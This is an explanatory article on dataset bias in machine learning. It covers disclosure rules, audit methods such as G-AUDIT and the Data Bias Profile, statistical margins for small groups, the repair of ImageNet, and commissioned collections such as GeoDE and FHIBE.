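Article 53 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, companies that release new ones in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training data, using the Commission's template. The template mainly covers sources, such as public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites and synthetic data, and has no section on bias. Article 53 also requires a more technical file, which must cover methods for detecting identifiable biases, where applicable. Regulators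 can ask to see this file, but the public has no right to read it.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. The summary must cover about a dozen points, including the data's sources, the number and types of examples, any cleaning, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. None of the points is about bias, so a developer could comply without mentioning that nearly all its wedding photographs came from Europe and North America, though the list of sources might help outsiders guess this.

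Neither the laws nor the conference rules require the makers of an existing dataset to go back and document it. Someone who uploads a table to Kaggle without submitting it to a conference can also say almost nothing about where it came from, as the uploaders of the stroke and diabetes tables did. Under Article 10, a company that used such a table to build a high-risk system would have to examine it.

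## How can one tell whether an existing dataset fits a new problem?

Suppose a company wants to build a phone app that uses a photograph of a mole to advise whether to see a doctor. It finds a public collection of 25,000 skin images with diagnoses. Before using the collection, the company can check where the images came from and how it is allowed to use them, who is in them, and whether the labels measure the right thing. It can then train a model and check how often it is wrong for each group of patients and how well it works on images from elsewhere. The early checks take little work, and if the collection fails one, the company may not need to do the later ones.

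### Origin and permitted use

The company should start with the licence and the datasheet, if there is one. Ciston (2025), in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, warns that just downloading some datasets can create legal liability, and that a new use can raise consent problems the makers never considered. A patient who let a hospital share a photograph for research may not have agreed to its use in a commercial app. Ciston also suggests checking repositories and news reports to see how others have used the dataset, which might reveal that its makers have withdrawn it.

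A failure at this stage can be enough to reject a dataset, and it should have been for the Kaggle stroke table. Passing is much weaker evidence that a dataset fits, because one with a clear licence and consenting patients can still include almost nobody with dark skin.

### Who is in the data?

The next step is to compare the dataset with the people the app will serve. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes how to do this for tissue images, using features such as patients' ages, diagnoses and the scanners used. The comparison needs a good estimate of the target population, which a company may not have before it launches a product. Even without one, the company can compare parts of the dataset with each other. For example, diagnoses may well vary with age, but if older patients' images mostly come from one scanner,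 a model could confuse the effects of age and equipment.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the patients in several public collections of chest X-rays. In the images it analysed from PadChest, one of these collections, most patients were over 65 and only 6.3% were under 40. A hospital that treats many students would have reason to hesitate before using PadChest.

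Web collections have no patient records, so anyone checking who is in them has to look for signs of people in the text and pictures. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024) organise this work around who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the two are associated. They advise starting with general questions, such as whether the data show people, because checking every group against every kind of content would produce more results than anyone could use.

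The framework was tried on C4 and LAION-400M from the point of view of a team that wants to reuse them. C4 contained about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones. Words for old age appeared only 110,000 times, often near "dementia" or "degeneration" and often on pages about medical conditions or anti-ageing products. In LAION-400M, several words for sexual identities were strongly associated with pornography. Deleting the sexual pictures could remove nearly half of the examples for some of these words, so a team might prefer to tag those pictures or add other ones.

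These were demonstrations, and Díaz and colleagues don't describe their classifiers in detail, so it is hard to judge how accurate the results are. The framework is more useful for planning an audit.

Counting the people in a dataset also can't show how much a shortage of one group will matter. In the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues described earlier, deleting a group's records often made little difference to fairness. A shortage is more likely to matter for skin images, where the groups look different.

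### Does the label measure the right thing?

If the skin collection's labels come from biopsies, they are probably good evidence of cancer. If the labels record a doctor's impression of a photograph, a model will learn the doctor's mistakes too. Even perfect cancer labels might not suit the app, because some benign growths also need treatment.

*AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. The algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Finding this bias required asking whether cost was a good measure of need, since checking the bills for mistakes would not have revealed it.

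Statistics can help to find suspicious labels. The Data Bias Profile that Ceccon and colleagues propose has three measures. One is the difference between two groups' shares of the data. Another is how well the other information in the dataset predicts which group a person belongs to, measured by the AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction). The third looks for label bias by training a model and comparing how well it separates favourable from unfavourable outcomes in each group:

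separation difference = ½(*W* + *X*).

*W* is the AUC within the advantaged group minus the AUC within the disadvantaged group. *X* is the probability that the model ranks an advantaged person with a favourable outcome above a disadvantaged person with an unfavourable one, minus the same probability with the groups swapped. If the AUCs are 0.90 and 0.80, and the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.70, the result is ½(*W* + *X*) = ½(0.10 + 0.25) = 0.175. A large positive value may mean that the disadvantaged group's labels are wrong.

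Ceccon and colleagues tested the measures by adding known biases to datasets. Each measure rose with the bias it was meant to detect and changed little otherwise. The exception was the separation difference, which barely changed when they added false labels to COMPAS.

The table gives some of the numbers behind their earlier finding that false labels do more harm when a model can infer someone's group. The last two columns show how much more often the model recognised favourable outcomes in the advantaged group than in the other, before and after the researchers changed all the other group's favourable training labels to unfavourable. For the X-rays, "favourable" means that a disease is present, since a correct diagnosis leads to treatment.

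| Dataset and groups | AUC for predicting the group | Gap with original labels | Gap with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 0.93 | 8 points | 55 points |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1.00 | 1 point | 48 points |
| COMPAS, white and Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 points | 15 points |
| Folktables, white people and others | 0.68 | 5 points | 9 points |

The profile also helped predict whether a remedy would work. It showed strong clues to marital status in Adult and weak clues to race in Folktables. Consistent with this, deleting the column most closely related to the group greatly reduced unfairness in Adult but hardly changed it in Folktables.

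But the separation difference can't prove that labels are wrong. The profile indicated considerable label bias against unmarried people in Adult, but the labels in Adult are incomes from a careful survey, so unmarried people's incomes may just be harder to predict. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. Their measures also handle only two groups at a time, and the researchers don't say how large a bias is too large.

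### Clues that give away the answer

The skin collection may also contain spurious correlations. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a program that had learned to associate doctors' pen marks on the skin with cancer. It produced 40% more false alarms on pictures with such marks.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool called G-AUDIT to find hidden bias in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it (ICT&Health, *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, July 2026). *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, the tool measures utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how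 well a model can work out the attribute from the image. An attribute is risky if it is high on both.

Utility is based on mutual information,

*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*A*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label and *H*(*Y*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the attribute. Suppose two clinics each supply 500 images, and 80% of one clinic's images show cancer but only 20% of the other's do. Before one knows the clinic, the chance of cancer is 50%, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. Knowing the clinic reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. G-AUDIT then adjusts the figure for chance and for the number of categories.

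The researchers tried the tool on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with missing information.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

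The riskiest attributes describe the image rather than the patient, and they probably reveal which camera or clinic the image came from. A model could detect the original height and width even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions.

A clue with a utility of only 0.05 can still harm a model's performance. To measure the effect, the team added an artificial mark to the images and varied how strongly it was linked to the diagnosis. They trained models on these images, then tested them on images in which the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the link was as strong as those for year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was easy to see and its meaning was completely reversed.

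The zero for skin colour means that knowing a person's skin colour barely helps predict the diagnosis in these data. That would also be true if nearly everyone in the collection had light skin, so the zero doesn't show that the collection suits people with dark skin. G-AUDIT is designed to find misleading clues, so it can't replace a count of how many people with each skin colour are included.

In another test, on doctors' notes, the medical department was more informative than race or sex about two of the three kinds of stigmatising language studied. But about 95% of the patients in the hospital's paediatric department were Black, so a model that relied on the department could still treat Black patients differently.

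Someone with medical knowledge has to interpret G-AUDIT's results, since an attribute such as age may be a legitimate reason to suspect a disease. The tool also examines only the attributes it is given. In ICT&Health's example, one clinic often put rulers in its photographs, but G-AUDIT can't rank rulers as a risk unless somebody has recorded which photographs contain them. It might still find the problem indirectly, through the clinic or camera attribute.

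### How large is the error for a small group?

Once the company has trained a model, it can compare error rates between groups. Suppose it tests the model on 5,000 images, of which 2% show dark skin. That is only 100 images. If the model is right about 85 of them, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100) = 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The true accuracy could therefore easily be anywhere from 78% to 92%. For the other 4,900 images, the same accuracy would have a margin of only 1 point. If the model scored 90% on those, the company couldn't tell whether the 5-point gap was real.

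Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. To reach a margin of 1 point for dark skin, the company would need about 4,900 images of dark skin, which means a test set of 245,000 if their share stays at 2%. It would need far fewer images in total if it deliberately looked for more images of dark skin.

Dividing the images into smaller groups makes the estimates less certain. If half of the 100 images show women, the margin of error for darker-skinned women is 10 points. If only ten of the 100 show cancer and the model finds eight of them, its true detection rate could be from about 49% to 94%. For a medical app, the detection rate may matter more than overall accuracy.

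Planning the test in advance avoids some of this. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* reports on two models considered for helping clinicians decide which patients to talk to about their future care. The team calculated the minimum number of patients it needed, then collected labels from clinicians. When a model flagged a patient, the clinicians' labels agreed at least 76% of the time. But one model, from the software company Epic, tended to miss more of the Hispanic men whose race was recorded as "Other".

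Even a large test can't reveal mistakes that its labels share with the training data, as with the arrest records in COMPAS.

### When nobody recorded the groups

Many of these checks require knowing who belongs to which group, but datasets often don't include this information. For example, MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, didn't include patients' age or sex when *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* examined it. There can be good reasons not to collect more sensitive information, such as race, religion and sexual orientation.

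A program can guess the groups, but if a group is small, even an accurate program can give misleading results. Suppose a program guesses skin colour correctly for 95% of people with dark skin and 95% of everyone else. In the test of 5,000 images, it would find 95 of the 100 images of dark skin, but it would also put 245 of the other 4,900 in the same group. Almost three quarters of the "dark-skinned" group would therefore have lighter skin.

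If the diagnostic model is really right 70% of the time for dark skin and 90% for the rest, its measured accuracy for the guessed group would be

(95 × 0.70 + 245 × 0.90) ÷ 340 = 84%.

A gap of 20 points would look like one of about 6 if the two programs' mistakes are unrelated. If both tend to fail on badly lit pictures, the result could be wrong in either direction.

Some groups are hard to identify. Díaz and colleagues couldn't count nonbinary people in C4 because they had no reliable way to tell when "they" referred to one person. They also point out that Hispanic surnames are common in both Latin America and the Philippines, so a list of names can't distinguish the two. They add that a list of words about disability from thirty years ago would be quite different from one written today.

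Asking people is usually more reliable, though some may refuse. The company doesn't have to ask everyone in its training data. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce data with reliable group labels mainly for testing. Labels for a few hundred people can reveal a gap that the company would otherwise miss.

### Testing on data from elsewhere

A test set taken from the same collection as the training data shares its cameras, clinics and collection practices, so a program can score well on it and still do poorly on data from elsewhere. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a program on each of six popular datasets to find pictures of cars, then tested each program on all six. The average score was 53.4% on the dataset a program had been trained on and 27.5% on the others. The program trained on Caltech-101, whose cars nearly all appear from the side, scored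 96.9% on that dataset and averaged 26.7% on the others.

The fairest way to compare these scores is to test programs with different training data on the same dataset, because some datasets are easier than others. The program trained on a dataset called PASCAL scored 35.2% on PASCAL and 43.9% on ImageNet. The higher score does not show that the program suits ImageNet better than PASCAL, because a program trained on ImageNet scored 57.4% on the same ImageNet test.

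For the mole app, the best outside test would use phone photographs from future users, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy where possible. Another public collection is a weaker test because it may have the same gaps. A poor result shows that there is a problem but not what causes it, and the company may be able to correct the problem by fine-tuning.

### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

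Torralba and Efros also invented a game called Name That Dataset. They trained a program on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 datasets and asked it where new pictures came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The datasets had different purposes, so some of this accuracy was to be expected. But when they used only pictures of cars, cropped from five datasets, the program scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One difference was that ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

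If two datasets were fair samples of the same visual world, nobody should be able to tell which one an image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the game with six much larger collections, training a program to guess the source of each image. The 84.7% accuracy mentioned earlier was for three of them, YFCC, CC and DataComp, and the program scored above 62% on every possible set of three. When they divided a single dataset at random and gave the parts different names, the program couldn't learn to tell the parts apart, so it must have been picking up real differences between the collections.

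Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that many of these differences have little to do with what the pictures show. They noticed that a network with only 7,000 parameters had scored 72.4% in Liu and He's study, while 20 human experts had averaged 45.4%. The collections' pictures had different original sizes, and resizing them to a standard size leaves faint traces.

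To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures and gave them to programs trained to recognise the three collections. The programs assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-by-100-pixel textures to DataComp, which has many pictures of about that size. When they shrank all the real pictures and enlarged them again, which hides some of the traces, the programs' accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

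They then tried to measure differences in content alone. They used DINOv2, which converts pictures into lists of numbers, and had another program sort the pictures into three clusters by similarity, without any information about which collection each came from. The clusters matched the collections only 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The remaining differences did seem to be in content. CC had more people and indoor scenes, DataComp more product pictures, and YFCC more landscapes and streets.

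So 85% greatly overstates how much the content of these collections differs, but 47% may understate it. If one collection has 70% dog pictures and 30% cat pictures, and another has the reverse, sorting the pictures perfectly by animal would identify a picture's collection only 70% of the time, even though the content differs considerably. The method also depends on DINOv2, which may miss differences that matter in specialised fields such as medicine.

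The company could run the same test on its own data by training a program to tell the public skin images from a sample of phone photographs. If the program succeeds, the company still has to find out which differences the program relied on. A difference in image size is little guide to whose skin is in the pictures, but it still matters because G-AUDIT found that image size was among the strongest misleading clues to cancer in ISIC 2019.

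## What does it take to repair a dataset or collect a better one?

Curators can fix some problems in a dataset, such as insulting labels, without collecting new images. But if a collection of skin images contains almost no dark skin, deleting or reweighting the existing images won't fix it. Repair is usually much cheaper than new collection, so it makes sense to ask first which problems it can fix.

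### Deleting categories from ImageNet

When ImageNet's makers built the dataset in 2009, they tried to keep insults out by dropping every category that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur. But WordNet had left many insults unmarked. In 2018 a team that included some of the original makers began to review all 2,832 categories of people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes the results.

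Twelve graduate students from four countries read each category's name and definition. They marked a category as unsafe if it was offensive in itself or could offend when applied to someone's photograph, as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist" could. They were told to mark any category they were unsure about.

Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each of the remaining categories, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Hobbyist" averaged 1.20, "job candidate" 2.64 and "skier" 4.50. The team recommended deleting the unsafe categories and not training models on any category that scored below 4.

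| | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All people | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Remaining | 158 | 133,697 |

Words that are hard to picture ended up with pictures partly because search engines return the most distinctive results. A search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume, and workers asked whether such a picture shows a Bahamian tend to say yes. A model trained on these pictures would learn to identify Bahamians by the costume.

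Yang and colleagues point out a weakness in the ratings, which measure how easily a word brings an image to mind, not whether a photograph can show what the word means. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. "Mother" scored 4.3, and its pictures mainly show women holding children.

Deleting categories also did not change who appears in the ones that were kept. Workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 100 pictures from each of 139 remaining categories. On average, only 6.2% of the skin-colour labels in a category were "dark". One exception was "first lady", at 51.9%, because most of its pictures show Michelle Obama.

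The team decided not to publish these labels because a wrong label could distress the person in the photograph. Instead, it proposed a web tool that would remove pictures of the larger groups until a category had the proportions a user wanted. The tool would also hold back 10% of the smallest group so that users couldn't work out the labels of the missing pictures.

In a category of 1,000 pictures, of which 62 show dark skin, an equal split between light, medium and dark skin would leave about 56 pictures of each, so the user would lose more than four fifths of the category. Balancing gender as well would leave even fewer, so the tool handles one characteristic at a time. Without the labels, nobody can use the balanced pictures to compare a model's error rates between groups.

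None of this changed the competition version, which most people use.

### What rebalancing does to a model

Losing data matters less when a dataset has billions of examples. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models to find out how rebalancing the data affects CLIP. They aimed for equal numbers of men and women, with each occupation equally common in both groups.

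Their algorithm gives each example a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of staying in the dataset. In a simplified version, let *s* be 1 for a picture of a woman and 0 for a picture of a man, let π be the share of women one wants, and let *y* be 1 if the picture shows a pilot and 0 otherwise. The algorithm looks for weights that bring the averages of

*q*(*s* − π) and *q*(*s* − π)*y*

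close to zero. The first average measures the balance of men and women, and the second measures the link between gender and being a pilot.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of men, 80 of them pilots, and 1,000 pictures of women, 20 of them pilots, with π at 0.5. If every picture stays, the male pilots add −40 to the second sum and the female pilots add +10. Keeping only 20 of the male pilots changes their contribution to −10, which brings the sum to zero. That leaves 940 men, so the algorithm also has to drop 60 women who are not pilots to keep the two groups equal. In the real data, it could satisfy its constraints while keeping about 90% of the examples.

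The two kinds of imbalance responded differently to balanced data. To test the first, the researchers had models choose between "man" and "woman" for ImageNet pictures, few of which show people. Using balanced data for just the last 10% of training was enough to make the models choose more evenly. The links between gender and occupation changed slowly, in proportion to how much of the training used balanced data, whether it came early or late.

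Briefly fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model on balanced images may remove its general preference for one gender but leave most of its association between men and pilots. This fits the earlier finding that balancing online biographies by gender hardly changed a text classifier's bias.

Such links are hard to remove partly because they can depend on associations with other objects. A cockpit looks like a machine, and a model may have learned elsewhere to associate machines with men. The researchers also tried balancing related objects, such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced the general preference but weakened the effect on occupations, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

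Balancing also removed many pictures of people. The models got better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions on COCO, where people appear in more than 40% of the pictures. The loss disappeared when the team used SigLIP, a newer design, and filtered out badly matched captions. With those changes, balancing raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% on ImageNet and from 86.0% to 87.1% on finding captions in COCO.

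The SigLIP models also had to choose which of two pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, showed someone with a given occupation. On the FairFace set of faces, for the occupation with the largest gap, the unbalanced model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the balanced model about 65%. On two other sets of pictures, balancing reduced the largest gap by 12% and 28%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough by itself, and recommend using balanced data from the beginning of training.

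### Commissioned photographs

Rebalancing works only if a dataset has some examples of each group. If it has no pictures of the stoves people use in Lagos, someone has to photograph them.

For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 workers, recruited through a company called Appen, to take 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object. Several studies described earlier used this dataset as a test. The pictures are spread about evenly over Africa, the Americas, Europe, and East, South-East and West Asia. Workers had to take new photographs, make the object fill at least a quarter of the frame and avoid showing people. The pictures cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time.

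People usually put a photograph online because it shows something interesting, so web collections contain few pictures of ordinary dustbins. Commissioning photographs avoids this problem. The stoves in GeoDE, a commissioned dataset, look more used than those in ImageNet. But the wording of the requests still mattered, and the GeoDE team received too few photographs of stoves until it explained that any cooking surface counted.

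CLIP recognised 85.8% of the objects in European photographs and 78.7% of those in African ones. For fences, the figures were over 88% and 60%.

The team also trained two simple classifiers on 38,353 pictures each. One set came entirely from ImageNet, and the other included 29,820 pictures from GeoDE. Including GeoDE raised accuracy on other GeoDE photographs from 66.9% to 87.8% and reduced the gap between Europe and Africa from 7.2 to 3.3 points. Some of that gain must come from training and testing on photographs taken under the same instructions. Accuracy also rose from 60% to 69% on Dollar Street, which other people had photographed, and this is better evidence that the improvement generalizes.

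### Photographs of people who agreed

GeoDE was designed to leave out people, so it isn't suitable for testing programs that analyse faces or bodies. Sony AI, a research company, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) for that purpose in November 2025. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). The participants came from more than 80 countries and areas (Sony AI, 2025, *Introducing FHIBE*).

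Sony's contractors recruited adults who signed a consent form, sent in photographs of themselves and received at least the local minimum wage. Participants stated their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, whereas strangers had guessed such details for ImageNet and "Gender Shades". If a participant later withdraws, Sony deletes their pictures, issues a new version of the dataset and tells users to delete the old one, but it can't undo research or software others have already produced.

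Collecting FHIBE's images cost about $308,500, and checking them, legal advice and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. That comes to about $74 a photograph, nearly 70 times the price of one in GeoDE, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. The comparison is a little unfair because FHIBE's pictures come with much more information, such as outlines of each person's body. The project took three years, and its leader recalls in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that the team hadn't expected the dataset to be such a big undertaking.

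Xiang's team used FHIBE to test existing models, and a Springer Nature Communities post, *FHIBE*, summarises the results. Models tended to do better on younger people and people with lighter skin, though this varied by model and task. CLIP got some people's gender wrong because of their hairstyle. FHIBE's extra information was useful here, because researchers can trace errors to hairstyles only if somebody has recorded them. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with rural places and with crime.

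The dataset is still small for comparing narrow groups. Sony planned for 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, or about 40 people each. For a program that is right 85% of the time, the margin of error in each group would be about 11 percentage points. Having several photographs of the same person does little to reduce that margin. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* warns that the number of examples needed grows with every characteristic to be balanced. Splitting each of the 50 groups by four skin tones would leave about ten people in each subgroup.

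Sony excluded children from its dataset for privacy reasons, although including them would have made it more useful. It also excluded residents of mainland China and of four American states, including California and Texas, presumably for legal reasons. Participants had to pass a short English test. Older people are under-represented, and so are people with lighter skin, whereas datasets usually under-represent people with darker skin.

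### Text chosen by its licence

The makers of several recent text collections focused more on copyright than on bias. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, gathered out-of-copyright and openly licensed English text from 30 sources. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, did something similar for a Dutch language model, but also required that sources not contain large amounts of harmful or biased text.

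| | Common Pile | GPT-NL |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 8 terabytes | 36 billion Dutch tokens, plus other languages and computer code |
| Wikipedia | Yes | No, because its licence requires people to share adaptations on the same terms |
| YouTube | New transcripts from over 2,000 hand-picked channels | Existing transcripts, machine-translated into Dutch |
| Text by language models | No | Only to translate or rephrase sources that people can trace |
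| Harmful text | Software removes toxic passages | Software removes harmful language, and riskier collections get less weight in training |

Kandpal and colleagues judged their collection mainly by training models on it. Their two models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with similar amounts of computing. This is good evidence that open text can produce a capable model, but the tests covered knowledge, reasoning and programming, not how the models treat different groups of people.

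Choosing text by licence also skews a dataset. The Common Pile has plenty of research papers, patents and court decisions, but little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sport. Its makers also reused Dolma's toxicity classifiers, which had been trained on an older set of labelled comments. Any bias in those labels could affect which passages entered the new collection.

A program that identifies Dutch may give dialects a lower score, much as the English filters described earlier gave low scores to pages from Asia. To address this bias, the Dutch team read samples from each source, especially passages close to the cut-off, and adjusted the settings before filtering the rest.

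Van Oort and colleagues expect moderated sources to contain less harmful bias than the open web, but they do not report having measured this. They knowingly kept old archive material with a lot of harmful content because it is a record of Dutch culture, and they advise users to inspect it. By their count, about 57% of the Dutch text comes from councils, parliament and other government publications, and another 17% is translated YouTube speech. A model trained only on this collection would be much better at processing the language of council minutes than the language teenagers use.

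In *Dynaword*, Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their Danish collection has too much legal text and little from social media. They also measured one effect of choosing different sources by training a small model from scratch on their collection and another on the same amount of text from its predecessor, Danish Gigaword. On text in a dialect from southern Jutland, the model trained on the new collection had a perplexity of 144, compared with 219 for the other model (lower is better). This is evidence that the new collection covers the dialect better, but it doesn't show that a model trained on it treats the dialect's speakers fairly.

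### Can a better dataset be neutral?

One objection to this work is that it only replaces one set of choices with another. GeoDE's countries depended partly on where Appen had workers. Most of its African photographs come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and most of those from the Americas come from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. The workers needed a phone with a good enough camera, so the dataset probably includes few of the poorest homes.

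GeoDE is also a poor substitute for some other kinds of photograph. In one test, a classifier needed 3,000 GeoDE pictures to do as well on Dollar Street as one trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures. On GeoDE, a classifier trained on 4,788 Dollar Street pictures did worse than one trained on 250 GeoDE pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues take this as a sign that GeoDE's pictures are more useful for training, but it also shows how much two deliberately diverse collections can differ.

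Someone also has to decide what proportions a balanced dataset should have, and Yang and colleagues left this choice to the user. Equal numbers of men and women might suit a program that has to recognise both equally well, while census proportions might suit a study of who does which job.

This objection works well against the claim that a dataset represents the whole world. It is much weaker against the claim that GeoDE is a better test than ImageNet for an app that people will use in Nigeria, because a dataset doesn't have to be neutral to be better for a particular use.

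### Inclusion and surveillance

Better data on neglected groups can also make them easier to monitor. A face-recognition program that rarely identifies darker-skinned women correctly is unfair to those who need it to unlock a phone. But if the police use the program to identify people at a demonstration, some of those women may prefer not to be recognized. An inaccurate program does not reliably protect them, though, because it could also match them to someone else's photograph and get them arrested.

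Sony responded by restricting how people may use FHIBE. Users can't train models on it, except to detect or reduce bias, and can't use it to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition. A test set would be little help in building a surveillance system, and a supplier with bad intentions might ignore the restrictions. The rule on evaluation also prevents a company that supplies the police from using FHIBE to find out whether its program often misidentifies Black women.

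Participants also take on some risk. Before signing up, they received a warning that strangers might misuse their pictures, for example to make deepfakes. Hutiri and Hoag compare this risk to that of posting photographs on social media. The comparison seems fair for many people, but less so for someone whose pronouns could expose them to discrimination at home. Participants could decline to state their pronouns for this reason, which protects them but leaves a gap in the data.

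### Will anyone use it?

A better dataset achieves little if researchers keep using the old one. As described earlier, hardly any pretrained models had used the repaired ImageNet, and Adult remains popular even though a census-based replacement exists.

GeoDE has done better. At least four of the studies described earlier used it, including one by a researcher who had helped to make it. They mostly used it alongside ImageNet, as an extra test of whether a model works everywhere. A new dataset may be easier to adopt this way, since researchers can add a test and keep their comparisons with older work. An extra test can expose a bias, but it doesn't remove the old data from training.

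It is too early to judge FHIBE. Xiang told AIhub that many institutions had downloaded it and that teams at Sony were using it to check their own models. Downloads don't show whether anyone changed a model as a result.

### Who pays for data work?

Few universities could spend $750,000 on 10,000 photographs. A research grant could cover the $67,000 that GeoDE cost, but that is still a lot of money when ImageNet is free to download. If only large companies can afford careful collection, they will also decide whom to include and what others may do with the data.

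Making a dataset public spreads its cost over many projects, since one institution pays and everyone else can use the data. Careful collection therefore depends on reuse as much as careless collection does, because a team can hardly justify FHIBE's price for a single paper.

Governments can also pay for this work. The Dutch economics ministry funded the GPT-NL project, and the Danish government supported Dynaword. Companies, public bodies and individuals can also keep adding sources to Dynaword after its first release. Its maintainers check the licences and write a datasheet for each source. They have found it hard to review small changes to very large files, which could let someone deliberately add harmful text unnoticed.

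Researchers have reasons besides money to avoid collecting data. Xiang says they often see it as a "thankless task" and a lesser scientific contribution than a new algorithm. The datasets track at NeurIPS helps by giving them a place to publish this work, but a researcher who needs results within a year still has good reason to download an existing dataset.

In *Lessons from Archives* (2019), Jo and Gebru propose that computer scientists learn from archivists, who have been collecting records of people's lives for much longer. Jo and Gebru want a more interventionist approach, in which curators decide whose lives a collection should record and then look for the material, instead of taking whatever is easiest to get. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises two of their other proposals. One is a new field of research on gathering, labelling and documenting data and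 monitoring the ethics of this work. The other is a system of consortia like those through which libraries and archives share material to save money. The consortia would also give smaller institutions a say in the data and a share of its ownership.

The consortia seem the most practical of these ideas because their members would split the cost. Ten universities could each pay a tenth of the price of a dataset like GeoDE and recruit photographers in their own regions. Archivists' experience is less reassuring about bias, since states set up the earliest archives to help them govern, and the harmful passages in the Dutch collection came from archives.

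Careful selection is also hard at the scale language models need. The GPT-NL team started with about 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch web text that seemed to have an open licence. After strict filtering and checking the largest websites by hand, it had 37 million words left.
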